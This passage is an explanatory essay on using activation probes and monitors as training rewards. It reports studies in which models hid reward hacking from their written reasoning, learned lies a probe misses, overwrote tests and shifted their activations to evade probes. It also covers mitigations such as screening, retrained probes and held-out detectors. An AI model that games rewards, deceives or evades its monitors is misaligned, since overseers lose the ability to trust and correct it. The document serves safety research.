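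A developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule also gives up a form of supervision. For open-ended tasks, a person might have to investigate every claim in an answer to grade it properly. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using probes on a model's internal features as the reward instead, so that training favors claims the probes rate as factually correct. Without this reward, the developer has to rely on graders who may be easier to fool.

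### Google's accidental experiment

Google provided some evidence when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

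Solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because Google's measure counts features, not shortcuts.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the report's description of a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop, since a general effect of training should have appeared in both runs. Both were small experiments outside the training of any production model, so the numbers don't describe Argon itself.

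Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The incident is good evidence for that policy, but it concerns written reasoning, not activations. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still compute the same thing internally, so a detector that reads activations might have caught the shortcuts the model didn't mention.

### A lie detector in the reward

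Cundy and Gleave tested a detector that reads activations. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to help label the rest. The labels imitated two kinds of reviewer, a cheap one who prefers a lie if nobody points it out, and an expensive one who checks every answer the probe flags. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the probe caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2.

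If the probe catches a share r of lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

This is less than 1 whenever r is above one third, so a probe that catches half of all lies should make honesty score higher than lying. In the experiments, however, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training favors those that score best, made more than 85% of answers deceptive when the probe caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. The calculation fails because it treats lies as random, when training can favor the kinds of lie that the probe tends to miss, and those score 2 points each.

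With a better probe, the same training produced mostly honest models. The table gives three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

The method in the last row never lets the model try out its own answers. Instead, the model sees one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question and learns which one is labeled as preferred. It therefore has little chance to discover what the probe misses, and its deception rate stayed below 25% across realistic levels of probe accuracy. However, such methods usually produce less capable models than reinforcement learning does.

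Cundy and Gleave also varied how far training could move the model from its starting point. In their reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximize is

reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. With a probe that caught roughly 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell toward zero as β increased. An honest starting point therefore protects the model if training holds it close enough. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this will be practical for the largest models, because developers increasingly set β very low when they train models to reason.

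The probe in this study always read the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The trained models could therefore lower their scores only by changing what they wrote, and their internal states may have remained readable. Many of the lies from the model in the second row scored just below the alarm threshold but far above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

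### When the probe reads the model in training

A frozen copy of the original model is harder to corrupt, but it only shows how the original would process a text. Mechanistic anomaly detection has to examine the model that produced the output. Wong and colleagues therefore probed the activations of the model being trained, Qwen3-4B. It was learning to solve programming problems, but it could also pass them by overwriting the tests. They trained the model to answer without written reasoning. Each experiment used ten runs that differed in the order of the training data.

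When an alarm simply cost the model points, most runs still ended in cheating. To find out why, Wong and colleagues compared the probe with an artificial detector that knew the truth and gave the wrong verdict at random. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the arithmetic below takes an alarm to cost 3. With a detector that is right 90% of the time,

- cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average;
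- an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

Honesty earns a higher reward here, and the model can't improve on the 0.8 points it gets from cheating because random errors have no pattern to learn. Artificial detectors with 90% and even 70% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had scored the same or higher before training. A detector's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in training, where the predictability of its mistakes matters more.

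Wong and colleagues also tested whether training had changed the model's internal states or only its answers. They ran each answer through both the trained model and the original one and compared the probe's scores, which lie between 0 and 1. If the same text scores as less suspicious in the trained model, that model's activations have shifted relative to the probe. With the ordinary penalty, scores were 0.24 lower on average in the trained model. At first the model benefited from mistakes the probe was already making, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common.

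A probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating did much better at preventing it. In repeats of the three runs that had supplied those examples, cheating did not take hold and the activations did not shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores fell by 0.32. A developer who checked only the answers would have seen a success and missed that the model was learning to evade the probe.

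Other researchers got different results from similar penalties. Wong and colleagues say their finding contradicts work by Taufeeque and others earlier in 2026. That work found that training against probes could lead to either honesty or concealment, but did not find that an ordinary penalty was enough to change the activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found that a probe used only as a reward still detected harmful answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for a model trained without any penalty for harm.

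The same paper found that the probe's AUROC fell sharply when training used the probe's gradient, which shows how each weight affects the probe's score. The AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. On one model it was 0.30 after 400 updates, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using only the probe's score as a reward clearly degrades the probe less, but the results of Wong and colleagues show that it isn't always safe.

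### How hard to push

A model can still gain reward by cheating if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty can lead it to learn mainly about the detector. Wong and colleagues found that as the penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward, fewer runs ended in cheating, but the activations shifted more. With a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

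Screening is a less risky way to use a probe. The developer drops flagged answers from the training data instead of penalizing them, so training never directly teaches the model to avoid being flagged. This completely prevented the shift in activations. It did not prevent cheating, because any cheat the probe missed still earned full reward. Screening had no benefit for detectors that use a language model to judge the text.

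Developers can also reduce the incentive to cheat. When the programming problems were easier, so that the model could solve 49% of them at the start instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Honest work earned more reward, so the model had less to gain from cheating.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical conversations, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A simple probe penalty had no effect, but combining screening, a lower alarm threshold and easier questions cut the rate of such answers by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did much worse when the model wrote biographies and could earn reward by inventing details. It had caught 68% of inventions in the probe's training data but caught only about 30% of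 those that emerged as the model learned, and the improved method cut the rate by only 9 percentage points. Using a stronger language model as a judge, with a lower threshold, cut it by 86 percentage points.

For now, models seem to need some training to hide from monitors that read their activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that off-the-shelf models did not evade these monitors unaided, but a fine-tuned model could.

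### Training a model to stay readable

If training can make a model harder to read, it may also be able to make one easier to read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) attempts this for written reasoning that earlier training has made less informative. It rewards mutual information, the amount that the reasoning R reveals about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model takes a shortcut half the time, H(Y) is one bit. If a reader can use the reasoning to predict the shortcut with 90% accuracy, H(Y | R) is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information. If the reasoning doesn't help the reader predict the shortcut, it provides none.

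The method uses no detector and no labels for bad behavior, so it doesn't reward the model for avoiding an alarm. High mutual information could also come from a private code that only the model understands, so the method penalizes new links between reasoning and outputs. Even if the method works perfectly, the reasoning only has to indicate what the model will do. It can leave out some of the computation that a mechanistic detector would examine.

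When a detector reads activations, the most promising approach is to keep updating it during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe could reduce the probe's penalty to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. With probes updated throughout training, the model became safer and more honest, and new probes could still recognize harmfulness and dishonesty in its activations. The paper leaves open whether this would hold under stronger optimization.

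New probes also recovered the signal in the experiments where the original probe had dropped to 0.30, reaching an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. The model still encoded the information, but in a place the original probe did not measure. This is encouraging only for a developer who has labeled examples of the behavior, and there are none for a betrayal that has never happened.

Another option is to train the model instead of the probe, so that harmful states stay recognizable when someone tries to disguise them. Bailey and colleagues tried this and found that it made disguise harder but not impossible.

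Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the others. How much this helps depends on how different the detectors are. Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge until its accuracy had fallen by 43%, then tried three judges that were not used in training. Those judges' accuracy had fallen by 30% to 34%. The study did not test a different kind of detector that had also been kept out of training.
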